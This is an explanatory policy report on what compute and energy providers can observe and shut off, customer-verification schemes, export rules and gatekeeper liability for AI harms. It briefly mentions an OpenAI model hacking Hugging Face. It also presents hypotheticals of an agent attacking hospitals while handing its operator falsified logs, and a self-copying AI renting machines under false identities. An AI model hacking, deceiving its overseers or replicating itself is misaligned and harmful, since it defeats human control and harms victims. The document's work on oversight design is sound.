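# Liability and duties of compute and energy providers for the AI systems they power, and electricity supply as a point of regulatory control

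## Who hosts and powers an AI system, and what each of them can see and stop

Compute and energy providers are the companies that supply AI systems with machines, buildings and electricity. They raise two questions: what they owe to people whom an AI system harms, and whether a government could supervise AI or stop a particular system through them. Both became practical in July 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and members of Congress from both parties proposed a law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026).

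Liability and duties depend on who owns what. The company whose name is on a chatbot may not own the computers it runs on or the building that houses them, and it almost certainly does not own the power lines.

### From the power plant to the answer

The electricity a chatbot uses to answer a question comes from a generator, such as a gas plant a hundred kilometers away. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power across the region, and a grid operator, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic states or ERCOT in Texas, keeps supply and demand on those lines balanced from moment to moment. The utility, which delivers electricity to customers under regulated terms, lowers the voltage at a substation and meters what goes into the data center. In the United States, no single authority oversees this whole route. Federal regulators and regional grid operators govern the wholesale side, while the states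 largely oversee retail rates and local distribution. War on the Rocks' *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* attributes disputes over who pays for new lines to this division.

The data center usually owns the equipment past the meter. Switchgear, a bank of heavy breakers, distributes the power and can switch the site from the grid to its own generators. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep the machines running during the changeover. *Energy demand from AI*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, lists both the UPS and the backup generator among the standard parts of a data center. This backup equipment makes it doubtful that opening a breaker at the substation would stop the machines. In July 2024, for example, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia made 60 data centers leave the grid at once, according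 to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard.

The current flows from the UPS to a server, a computer that may hold several AI accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Some servers are in a colocation data center, where the operator provides the building, power and cooling and the tenants bring their own machines. Others belong to a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power through customer accounts. The servers hold the model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer is the company that produced the weights. The deployer is the company that puts the model to use, and may be the developer or a customer. The deployer's software passes the question to the model, and the chips use the weights to compute an answer, which goes back over the network.

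These roles can be split among separate companies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm falsified logs. The developer has a contract but no control over the agent or the hardware, and the deploying firm sees nothing wrong. The colocation operator presumably knows only that a tenant is using power and paying for it. The scenario was designed so that every safeguard fails, but none of its commercial arrangements is unusual.

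### What each party can see and stop

The table below sets out the ordinary case. Its entries for the compute provider follow *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which examines the privacy policies of large and small providers and reports interviews with six of them. Much of the right-hand column draws on a graduated list of emergency responses in the report by Colgan and colleagues.

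| Party | What it can observe | What it can switch off | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Flows and voltages across a region; demand from large connections | Load, through instructions to utilities and, where rules allow, to large customers | Knows nothing of the computing; acts to keep the grid stable |
| Utility | Megawatts at the site's meter | The site's grid supply | Cannot pick out one tenant; does not control on-site generation |
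| Colocation operator | Power per tenant; who enters the building | Power to a tenant's racks, backup included; network links that it runs | Does not see what the tenant's machines compute |
| Compute provider | Customer identity and billing; chip-hours per account; power and network traffic of a cluster | An account or the machines assigned to it | Does not normally inspect customers' code or data |
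| Deployer | Content of requests and answers; its own users and logs | Its service; the credentials it has given the system | Misses credentials that the system obtained by itself |
| Developer | Content of requests, where it serves the model itself | The model on infrastructure it controls | Cannot recall copies running on other companies' machines |

Companies closer to the power plant know less about the AI systems they supply and have less selective ways to stop them. A utility that cuts off a colocation site cuts off every tenant in it, including any hospital that keeps its records there. Grid companies do not fully understand even the electrical behavior of data centers. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* covers draft recommendations that transmission owners install fault recorders to learn how data centers perform during disturbances.

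The grid operator also has less control over individual data centers than its place in the chain suggests. According to the energy scholars Luke and Harrison, when Winter Storm Fern struck in January 2026, the grid operators PJM and ERCOT and the utility Duke Energy needed authorization from the US energy secretary before they could give data centers certain emergency instructions. A group of state legislators from across the PJM region wants to give PJM more control by requiring data centers that join its grid to accept interruptible service, so that PJM could make them stop drawing power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, presents this proposal as a model.

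A compute provider knows a good deal about its customers without reading anything confidential. It bills by hardware and hours, so it has a record of how much computing each account could have done, which customers can hardly falsify. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the other information they give, such as names, addresses and payment details. The provider can also revoke an account at will. But Heim and colleagues judged that in 2024 it could not act against a particular model, because finding out which model a customer is running means looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that receives a warning about a dangerous model therefore has to work out which accounts are running it before it can cut them off.

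A developer can effectively cut off access to its model as long as it also runs the service. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department export directive forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Hendrix's *The Debate Over xAI's Expansion in Memphis, Two Years In* (2026). No utility or landlord had to act. The same order would achieve much less against a model whose weights are free to download. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that such models, like any system on outside hardware, may be beyond the original developer's control.

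### Training and inference

Training produces the model. Over weeks or months, chips process an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights. Inference is the running of the finished model, as in the chatbot example. In a smaller stage between the two, often called fine-tuning, a company refines a trained model with more data. How large and noticeable a site has to be depends on which of these it is used for.

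A rough size for a training run comes from a simple product:

*C = N × p × u × t*

Here *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of chips, *p* the peak operations per second of one chip, *u* the share of that peak the run achieves, and *t* the time in seconds. Heim and colleagues applied such an estimate to 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. Assuming 90 days and 34 percent utilization, they estimated that the run would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia's rated peak for the arithmetic usual in training gives a figure nearer 40,000, so the estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 30 to 40 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

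A large training run is easy for a compute provider to notice. Heim and colleagues expected it to show tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use, with characteristic patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the outside world. Grid operators can sometimes notice it too, because the chips work in step, and electricity demand can jump or drop almost at once when a job starts or ends or when all the chips pause to save their progress.

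Inference is harder to detect than training. Serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a given system are, as Colgan and colleagues observe, more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. A popular chatbot fills large data centers because it has many users, but one copy of the model needs only a small part of such a site. According to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, data centers dedicated to training go wherever they can get power soonest, while those that must answer users quickly stay close to the fiber networks of places like northern Virginia. CSIS also expects progress in spreading training over several data centers, which would make training harder to detect.

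A government that monitored only the giant data centers might learn where a dangerous model was trained but not where it was running.

### How much power, and where

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA puts these amounts at 1.5 percent and about 3 percent of world electricity demand. They cover all data centers, including those that do ordinary web hosting and storage. Demand from AI-focused sites is growing fastest. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from all data centers rose by 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent. The trade outlet Enlit World, citing the same IEA study, reports that demand from AI-focused sites rose by 50 percent.

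Individual sites have grown out of all proportion to what came before. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), and the IEA puts large AI centers above 100 MW. The current record is ten times that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI with satellite images and permit filings, lists these as the biggest in November 2026:

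| Site | Power capacity for computing hardware |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | about 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | about 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | about 824 MW |

A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach a capacity of about 2,263 MW in 2028. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five such capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three largest sites is uncertain.

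Even these large sites account for a small part of the electricity that data centers use. If New Carlisle's hardware ran at full power for a year, it would use about 9 TWh, under 2 percent of what the world's data centers consumed in 2025. Epoch AI says that data centers below 100 MW are harder to find and may together consume a significant amount. The 60,000 chips in the example above would probably draw less than 100 MW.

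### Liability, duty and control

Arguments about these companies often confuse liability, duties and points of regulatory control, which the law can treat separately. Liability means paying for harm after it happens, as when a hospital loses its records to an AI agent, sues the company that rented out the machines, and wins damages. A duty is something a company must do beforehand, such as verifying a customer's identity before renting out ten thousand chips. A regulator can fine the company for skipping the check even if the customer turns out to be harmless. A point of regulatory control is a place in the supply chain where few actors hold something that AI needs, so a rule imposed there reaches many AI systems. Such a rule can apply to a company that has done nothing wrong.

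Control, duty and liability can exist separately. A utility can cut off power, so it is a natural candidate for control. But it sees only how many megawatts a customer draws, so it is hard to see what it should have noticed under any theory of liability that depends on fault. A compute provider might have a duty to keep records and also a safe harbor, a rule that shields it from liability as long as it keeps them. The directive to Anthropic exercised control without imposing a duty or liability, and Hendrix reports a complaint from the security executive Alex Stamos that it came with no written standard for the company to meet. Duty and liability are often linked, because a plaintiff who wants to establish liability will often start from a duty that the company neglected. But a company's ability to stop a harm does not by itself make the company liable for it.

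All of this assumes that the provider and the AI company are different companies, but often they are the same. xAI built the Colossus data centers around Memphis for its own AI products, including the chatbot Grok, and powered them with off-grid gas turbines, as Jacobs describes in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*. SAN's *Feds defend xAI data center's noisy turbines, citing national security* reports that the number of turbines at xAI's site in Southaven, Mississippi, has reached nearly 60. No outside utility supplies that power and no outside cloud provider hosts Grok, so a rule that tells providers to check their customers has no separate company to bind there. At Colossus 1, however, Epoch AI lists xAI (as SpaceXAI) as the owner and its competitor Anthropic as the user, which would make xAI the provider.

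Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and would not let an AI company escape the rules by classing its computing as internal. The rules would then cover the company, but it would be verifying itself, with no independent check. The problem may well spread to energy supply. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), from a firm that advises the industry, finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses still plan to generate all their power off the grid.

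There are four main positions on what to do with these companies. Heim and colleagues, and others who work on compute governance, want compute providers to verify their largest customers, keep records of what they use, report to the authorities and cut off those who break the rules. Supporters of liability want the companies that sell machines and power to bear part of the cost when an AI system they supply does harm. Defenders of neutral infrastructure want providers to serve every lawful customer on equal terms and leave judgments about an AI system's conduct to the courts and to the companies that build and deploy it. Supporters of regulation through the electricity supply want governments to attach safety conditions to very large power connections and to be able to cut them off in an emergency.

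## The case for making compute providers check, record and report on their customers

A cloud company that rents out ten thousand chips knows who pays for them and how long they have been running. Supporters of compute oversight want regulators to use that knowledge, because most rules for advanced AI depend on what developers report about themselves. Under those rules, a developer that trained a dangerous model in secret might well go unnoticed, even though its cloud provider would have billing records for the chips it used.

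*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones. A year later, Heim and colleagues expanded the proposal to give compute providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Both proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and would exempt ordinary cloud customers. Microsoft, one of the largest providers, had called for a KYC scheme before either paper appeared. This suggests the scheme is workable, though Microsoft can also afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals.

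These authors favor providers as intermediaries because there are few providers and each serves several AI developers. A provider can also end a rental at any moment, whereas export officials cannot recall a chip once it has left the country. Similar arrangements already exist. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and cloud companies are legally required to report child sexual abuse material.

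### The four roles

In its security role, a compute provider protects customers more than it supervises them. To prevent theft of a model's weights, it guards the building, updates firmware, keeps customers' work separate and runs firewalls. It can do this without knowing what the model does. Heim and colleagues thought the usual measures were good enough against opportunistic thieves if the customer also took precautions, but almost certainly too weak against state-backed hackers. They suggested that governments set higher standards for providers able to host frontier training, as they do for data centers that handle health or defense data.

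Providers already hold the identity and billing records described earlier, so a duty to keep records would mostly mean not deleting them. Heim and colleagues want legislation to specify which of these records a provider must keep. Governments could see industry-wide totals, while details about a customer would normally stay with the provider until an investigation required them. The records would matter most after an accident. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, an AI agent gives its operator falsified logs. A separate company's billing records would presumably be harder for the agent to alter.

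How hard it is to check the records depends on what the verifier wants to know. The most familiar check is of the customer's identity. Few customers need frontier-scale computing, so Heim and colleagues think a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, even commissioning intelligence reports on its owners.

The provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. A simple estimate applies the earlier formula for a training run to the customer's billing data, with an assumed rate of use. This gives an approximate upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have run several jobs or left chips idle. Data on memory traffic, power consumption and activity recorded by counters inside the chips would make the estimate more precise.

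It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. The published evidence that software can do this is encouraging but thin. In one study, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that nobody was trying to fool the software. They also say a 5 percent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs a year and ten of them are reportable. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, it produces about 50 false alarms, or five for every reportable job. Heim and colleagues would therefore have customers declare what they are doing, with software testing the declarations and human investigators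 handling doubtful cases.

A provider that respects its customers' confidentiality cannot look at their code or data, so it cannot check some things, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that trusted execution environments will eventually help. These are sealed areas of a chip that can certify a fact about a computation while hiding everything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

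In the enforcement role, a provider would restrict a customer's access to computing power. It could refuse to rent out a large cluster until the customer proved that it had notified the government of its training run. Later it could slow a job, stop it or close the account. Heim and colleagues kept this role separate from verification because a government may order a cutoff based on intelligence that the provider has never seen. They acknowledged that US law did not support the full role in 2024. Emergency economic powers covered foreign customers, while the Defense Production Act let the government demand information from domestic companies but did not provide for continuing supervision. They called for new legal authority and a way for customers to appeal.

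### From threshold to response

Egan and Heim's scheme applies the duties above a threshold, measured in total operations. They suggested starting at about the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which would have covered a handful of models. Regulators would lower the threshold as developers learned to do more with less computing, or raise it if society became better at coping with the risks. The provider would convert chip-hours into operations and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that it could check customers before they reached it. A customer who reached the threshold unchecked would lose access.

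For the identity check, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. It would compare these with government registries, ask what the computing was for, and find out about any subtenants. Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that spreads like a computer worm and tries to rent machines for copies of itself. Such a system would have to impersonate a legitimate company to pass the check.

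After the check, the provider would keep records of what it supplied or refused to supply, and watch for use that did not fit the customer's stated purpose. For example, if a customer had said it would only run a finished model, the provider would ask about any pattern of use typical of training.

The provider would report only customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. One criterion would be appearing on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled US goods. Others would be an unclear source of money, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, or a request for much more computing than today's leading models require. The computing criterion would presumably catch every leading developer each time it trained a bigger model. It may be useful as an early warning, but such a request is weak evidence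 of bad intent.

In response to a report, the government could ask questions, require a license, or tell the provider to pause or end the service. It could also penalize providers that skip their checks. Egan and Heim wanted substantial penalties from the start, because US banks had largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators began to fine them. When the provider and developer are the same company or close partners, Heim and colleagues see strong incentives to collude on false reports. They propose closer outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and perhaps licenses for the providers themselves.

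Egan and Heim designed this scheme for training and left inference to later work. A group that downloaded a finished model and ran it on a few dozen rented chips would stay far below the threshold.

### Splitting and resale

Some illustrative arithmetic shows both why billing records are useful and how a customer could get around them. Suppose that a training run needs 10²⁶ operations, and take that number as the threshold too. Suppose also that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated peak of an Nvidia H100. Then:

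*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours*

To finish in 90 days, the customer needs about 32,000 chips. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the bill comes to roughly $140 million, which is too large for any provider to overlook. Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000 chips, which would use about 130 million chip-hours over the same 90 days.

The customer could instead split the work equally among three providers, using them all at once or one after another.

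| | One provider | Three at the same time | Three one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented from each | 32,000 | 10,700 | 32,000 |
| Days at each | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Chip-hours on each bill | 69 million | 23 million | 23 million |
| Share of threshold | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Sets off a warning at 50% | Yes | No | No |
| Cluster could finish the run in 90 days | Yes | No | Yes |

If a customer split a run of 10²⁶ operations among three providers, each would bill for 23 million chip-hours. No single provider could recognize the run, and its share would not trigger even the first of Egan and Heim's warnings. Each provider would certainly notice a customer who spent $46 million, but it would have no way of knowing that the customer was also using the other two.

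Heim and colleagues' partial answer is to watch the rate of computing as well as the total. This works when the customer moves a half-trained model from one provider to the next, because the customer still needs 32,000 chips at a time. Each provider can see that such a cluster could complete a reportable run in three months.

A rate check does not help when the three providers work in parallel, because each sees only a third of the rate. Egan and Heim replied that the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so developers prefer one tightly connected cluster to several distant ones. That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. CSIS expects progress in spreading training over several data centers, and each advance makes parallel splitting easier.

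Providers could close the gap by comparing their customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim cite an official statement that a well-designed exchange of information about cyber threats would probably not raise antitrust concerns, and they ask for similar guidance on computing. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest. Neither measure helps if the customer uses a different shell company with each provider. Egan and Heim counted partly on a new federal registry of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, to address shell companies. The US Treasury weakened this part of their answer in March 2025 by exempting domestic companies from the registry.

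Resale creates a similar problem. A middleman might rent 30,000 chips under its own name and sublet them to a customer the provider would have refused. Egan and Heim would require the provider to ask about subtenants, but this relies on the middleman's honesty unless the law also binds the middleman.

### Privacy

Customers put their most valuable secrets on rented machines, and they may not want the provider to report to a government. Foreign customers have particular reason to worry. Heim and colleagues cite a figure of at least 42,000 accounts that the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to in 2022, under its foreign intelligence powers. They also mention a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services on request.

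The usual reply to privacy objections is that the provider would count hours of use, which it needs for billing anyway, without inspecting the contents. Only a few very large customers would come under scrutiny. Nearly all of these are companies, while privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals.

This answer is good for a scheme that only measures computing against a threshold, but it becomes weaker as schemes try to verify more. Heim and colleagues concede that some technical data useful for classifying a job could expose details of the customer's data. Even the size and timing of a training run can be a trade secret, and several of the largest providers, including Google and Microsoft, build AI models that compete with their customers'.

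Reporting customers across borders is also difficult. The EU's top court, for example, has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a European customer to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with the US government. This might satisfy close allies, but it seems very unlikely to work between the United States and China.

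### Attempts to make it law

The first US attempt went further than these proposals. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, to counter hackers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign training runs. Commerce combined the two in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that would have made US providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, whatever they rented. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the duty would have extended to foreign resellers, and the commerce secretary could have granted exemptions or restricted customers from particular countries.

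Providers would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large model useful for malicious hacking. The duty would have applied whenever the provider had "knowledge" of such a deal. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability of such a deal, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by ignoring signs of one.

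Heim and colleagues distanced themselves from the checks on every foreign customer, noting criticism that these would do little against hackers while harming privacy and the competitiveness of US providers. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign that Commerce has finalized it since. Trump revoked Biden's order, one of the two that the rule was meant to carry out.

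In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered American customers as well. It would have applied to operators of large computing clusters whenever a customer rented enough capacity to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

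A cluster counted as large if it could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that would take about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated peak for ordinary training arithmetic, so the 32,000-chip cluster in the example above might not have been covered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. He did not single out the cluster duties. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025, but it regulates developers and places no such duties on cluster operators.

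Other jurisdictions have mostly imposed different duties. The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but it requires developers to notify the European Commission when the computing used to train a model passes 10²⁵ operations. Data centers in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and data traffic, which reveals little about their tenants. The UK's policy, as Egan and Heim described it in 2023, was to avoid burdening companies that deploy AI, though officials were considering how to measure computing. Chinese law requires network operators to check users' real names for many online services, regardless of how much computing they rent.

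US policymakers have meanwhile shifted their attention from dangerous training runs to Chinese customers. US export controls can stop a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip, but they have not generally stopped it from renting the same chip in a third country, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government has alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers. The gap in the controls rests on the view that providing cloud computing is not an export, which Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) traces back almost twenty years.

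The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill requires a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would still have to decide which chips and customers to cover. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

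In December, however, congressional leaders agreed to attach a related measure, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defense bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that it includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill then, though it has passed one every year for half a century. A less strict proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would give legal cover to providers that choose to report.

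### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, Commerce used its existing power over chips to put an interim rule into effect without waiting for Congress. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." This measure is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The limit corresponds to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

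A supplier checks customers because it needs to show that it did not know of a forbidden use. It asks the foreign data center who its customers are and who owns them, and keeps the answers on file. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data center refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centers already providing access above the limit must still obtain a license, and have 90 days to do so.

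The rule resembles Egan and Heim's proposal in having a threshold, a check on owners, record-keeping, and a penalty for failing to report. But it applies based on where a customer is headquartered, and the risk of what the customer is training hardly matters. An American company training a dangerous model in Texas would not be covered. The rule also departs from Egan and Heim's advice to limit export restrictions on cloud access to organizations on the Entity List until the government had learned more about Chinese use.

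The rule handles splitting better than the original scheme. It limits the capacity a customer can have at any one time, so a customer gains nothing by moving from one provider to the next. It also adds together data centers that share work, and it covers access through intermediaries and customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company. The limit is much lower than the thresholds discussed so far. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 750 chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or about 2 percent of 10²⁶. But a customer who rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers would seem to stay below the limit at each one.

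### Flight abroad, and the cost to small providers

If one country imposes checks, customers can rent computing in another, whether they have something to hide or just want to avoid the paperwork. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access to US clouds for this reason. They thought American companies would lose business and China would be pushed to rely on its own computing. Heim and colleagues add that some governments might compete for these customers by promising light regulation, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

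Their remedy is to make the supply of chips conditional on the checks. The United States and its allies control the manufacture of the most advanced chips, so they could refuse to sell them to countries that do not supervise their providers. The November rule applies this pressure to individual data centers as well as to countries. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures such as import restrictions. A provider in Malaysia that wants American chips must now be able to say who its customers are, even if Malaysian law does not require it. Malaysia's trade minister also announced in November that data centers would have to disclose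 their chip imports and power use. Nvidia has gone further than the rule and will no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

So the objection is now somewhat weaker, at least for providers that need American hardware. The remedy works only while they need that hardware, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy could damage the US chip industry and its technological lead.

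Cost was the easiest objection to answer in 2023, because Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a few customers of a few rich companies. Customers that large spend tens of millions of dollars and negotiate their contracts with a sales team, so the provider already knows a good deal about them. A small cloud provider with a few hundred chips would have had no duties under the scheme.

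That reply depends on a high threshold, so it does not apply to the November rule. Running 750 H100s takes only about half a megawatt, less than a tenth of what a traditional data center uses, and many modest providers have that many chips. These providers now have to trace who owns their customers, find out whom those customers are working for, and satisfy their suppliers that they have done so. Unlike Microsoft, they may have no compliance department to do this work.

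A threshold low enough to catch a training run split into pieces also covers companies that will never host a whole run. As a compromise, Egan and Heim suggested light identity checks for cloud customers in general and full investigation only near the frontier threshold. Even the light checks would bring back the screening of ordinary customers that drew heavy criticism in 2024.

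## The case for making compute and energy providers pay for harm

A provider that skips a required customer check may owe the government a fine, but the fine does not compensate a hospital whose records an AI agent has destroyed. The hospital would normally sue the company that built or deployed the agent, which works only if that company can pay. Suppose a developer has $500 million in assets and its system causes $10 billion of harm. Even if the victims win in full, they will collect 5 cents on the dollar. The cloud company that rented out the machines may be far richer, and supporters of provider liability argue that it should pay part of the damages if it could have prevented the harm.

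Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof." Such a defendant also has too little reason to be careful. A safety measure that lowers the chance of the $10 billion harm by one percentage point is worth up to $100 million to society. But the developer can lose at most $500 million, so the measure is worth only $5 million to the developer's owners, who would save money by skipping it if it cost $20 million. If the provider were liable for the other $9.5 billion, the measure would cut its expected liability by $95 million, giving it a reason to insist on the measure. The provider could write the measure into the contract, charge risky customers more, require them to carry insurance, or turn them away.

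The case for making cloud providers liable rests on their ability to switch off the machines, which insurers cannot do. The need to compensate victims is not enough by itself, because a government could raise the same money through compulsory insurance for developers, and the insurers would also press for safety measures. The case also applies mainly when the developer or deployer has little money. OpenAI could presumably compensate Hugging Face for the July 2026 hack without help from its cloud provider.

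Hardly anyone defends the full position, in which both cloud companies and power suppliers would pay. No bill or lawsuit of 2025 or 2026 appears to seek damages from either of them for what a customer's AI system did, and the US proposals on customer checks rely on official penalties. Support for the idea comes mostly from older legal scholarship about third parties in general. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that US law already requires large companies to police others in fields such as environmental protection, employment and consumer protection, and makes them liable when they fail to. The paper's examples include banks that use outside call centers, oil companies that hire drilling contractors, and platforms that connect consumers with app developers. The app platforms are a closer match for cloud companies than the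 other two. A bank chooses its call center and can dictate how the staff talk to customers, whereas a cloud company is the AI developer's supplier and has less say over its work.

### Kraakman's four conditions

The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud were a central example. An auditor who will not sign the accounts can stop a fraudulent share sale, even without any power to arrest anyone. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such liability, which are roughly these:

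1. There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

A compute provider meets the first condition when its customer is judgment-proof, since no penalty can take more than the customer has. The word "misconduct" doesn't quite fit, though, because Kraakman was writing about people who break the law on purpose, while an AI agent may do damage that its owner never wanted and knew nothing about.

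The second condition looks easier to meet. A provider bills for chip-hours whatever the chips are doing, so it loses money when it closes an account. The internet provider in the US Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) was in a similar position. The music companies suing Cox pointed out that in about two years it had cut off 32 subscribers for copyright infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified to it. A customer that hacks hospitals could probably damage a cloud company's reputation more than subscribers sharing songs could damage Cox's.

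Providers have much more trouble meeting the third condition. A provider can stop a company in the middle of a huge training run by expelling it, because the company has few other places to go. But a company that runs a finished model on a few dozen chips can rent the same capacity from another provider, possibly on the same day. Most of the harm that worries supporters of liability would happen while a finished model is running.

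Whether a provider can detect misconduct at reasonable cost depends on what it has to detect. Zittrain describes three roles that Kraakman distinguished. A whistleblower alerts the authorities to possible wrongdoing, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to monitor and influence its behavior. A provider can be a bouncer fairly cheaply, for example by refusing customers on an official list. But if it must pay whenever a customer's AI system does serious harm, it will want to know what the system is doing, so it has to become a chaperone and read code and data that it has promised to leave alone.

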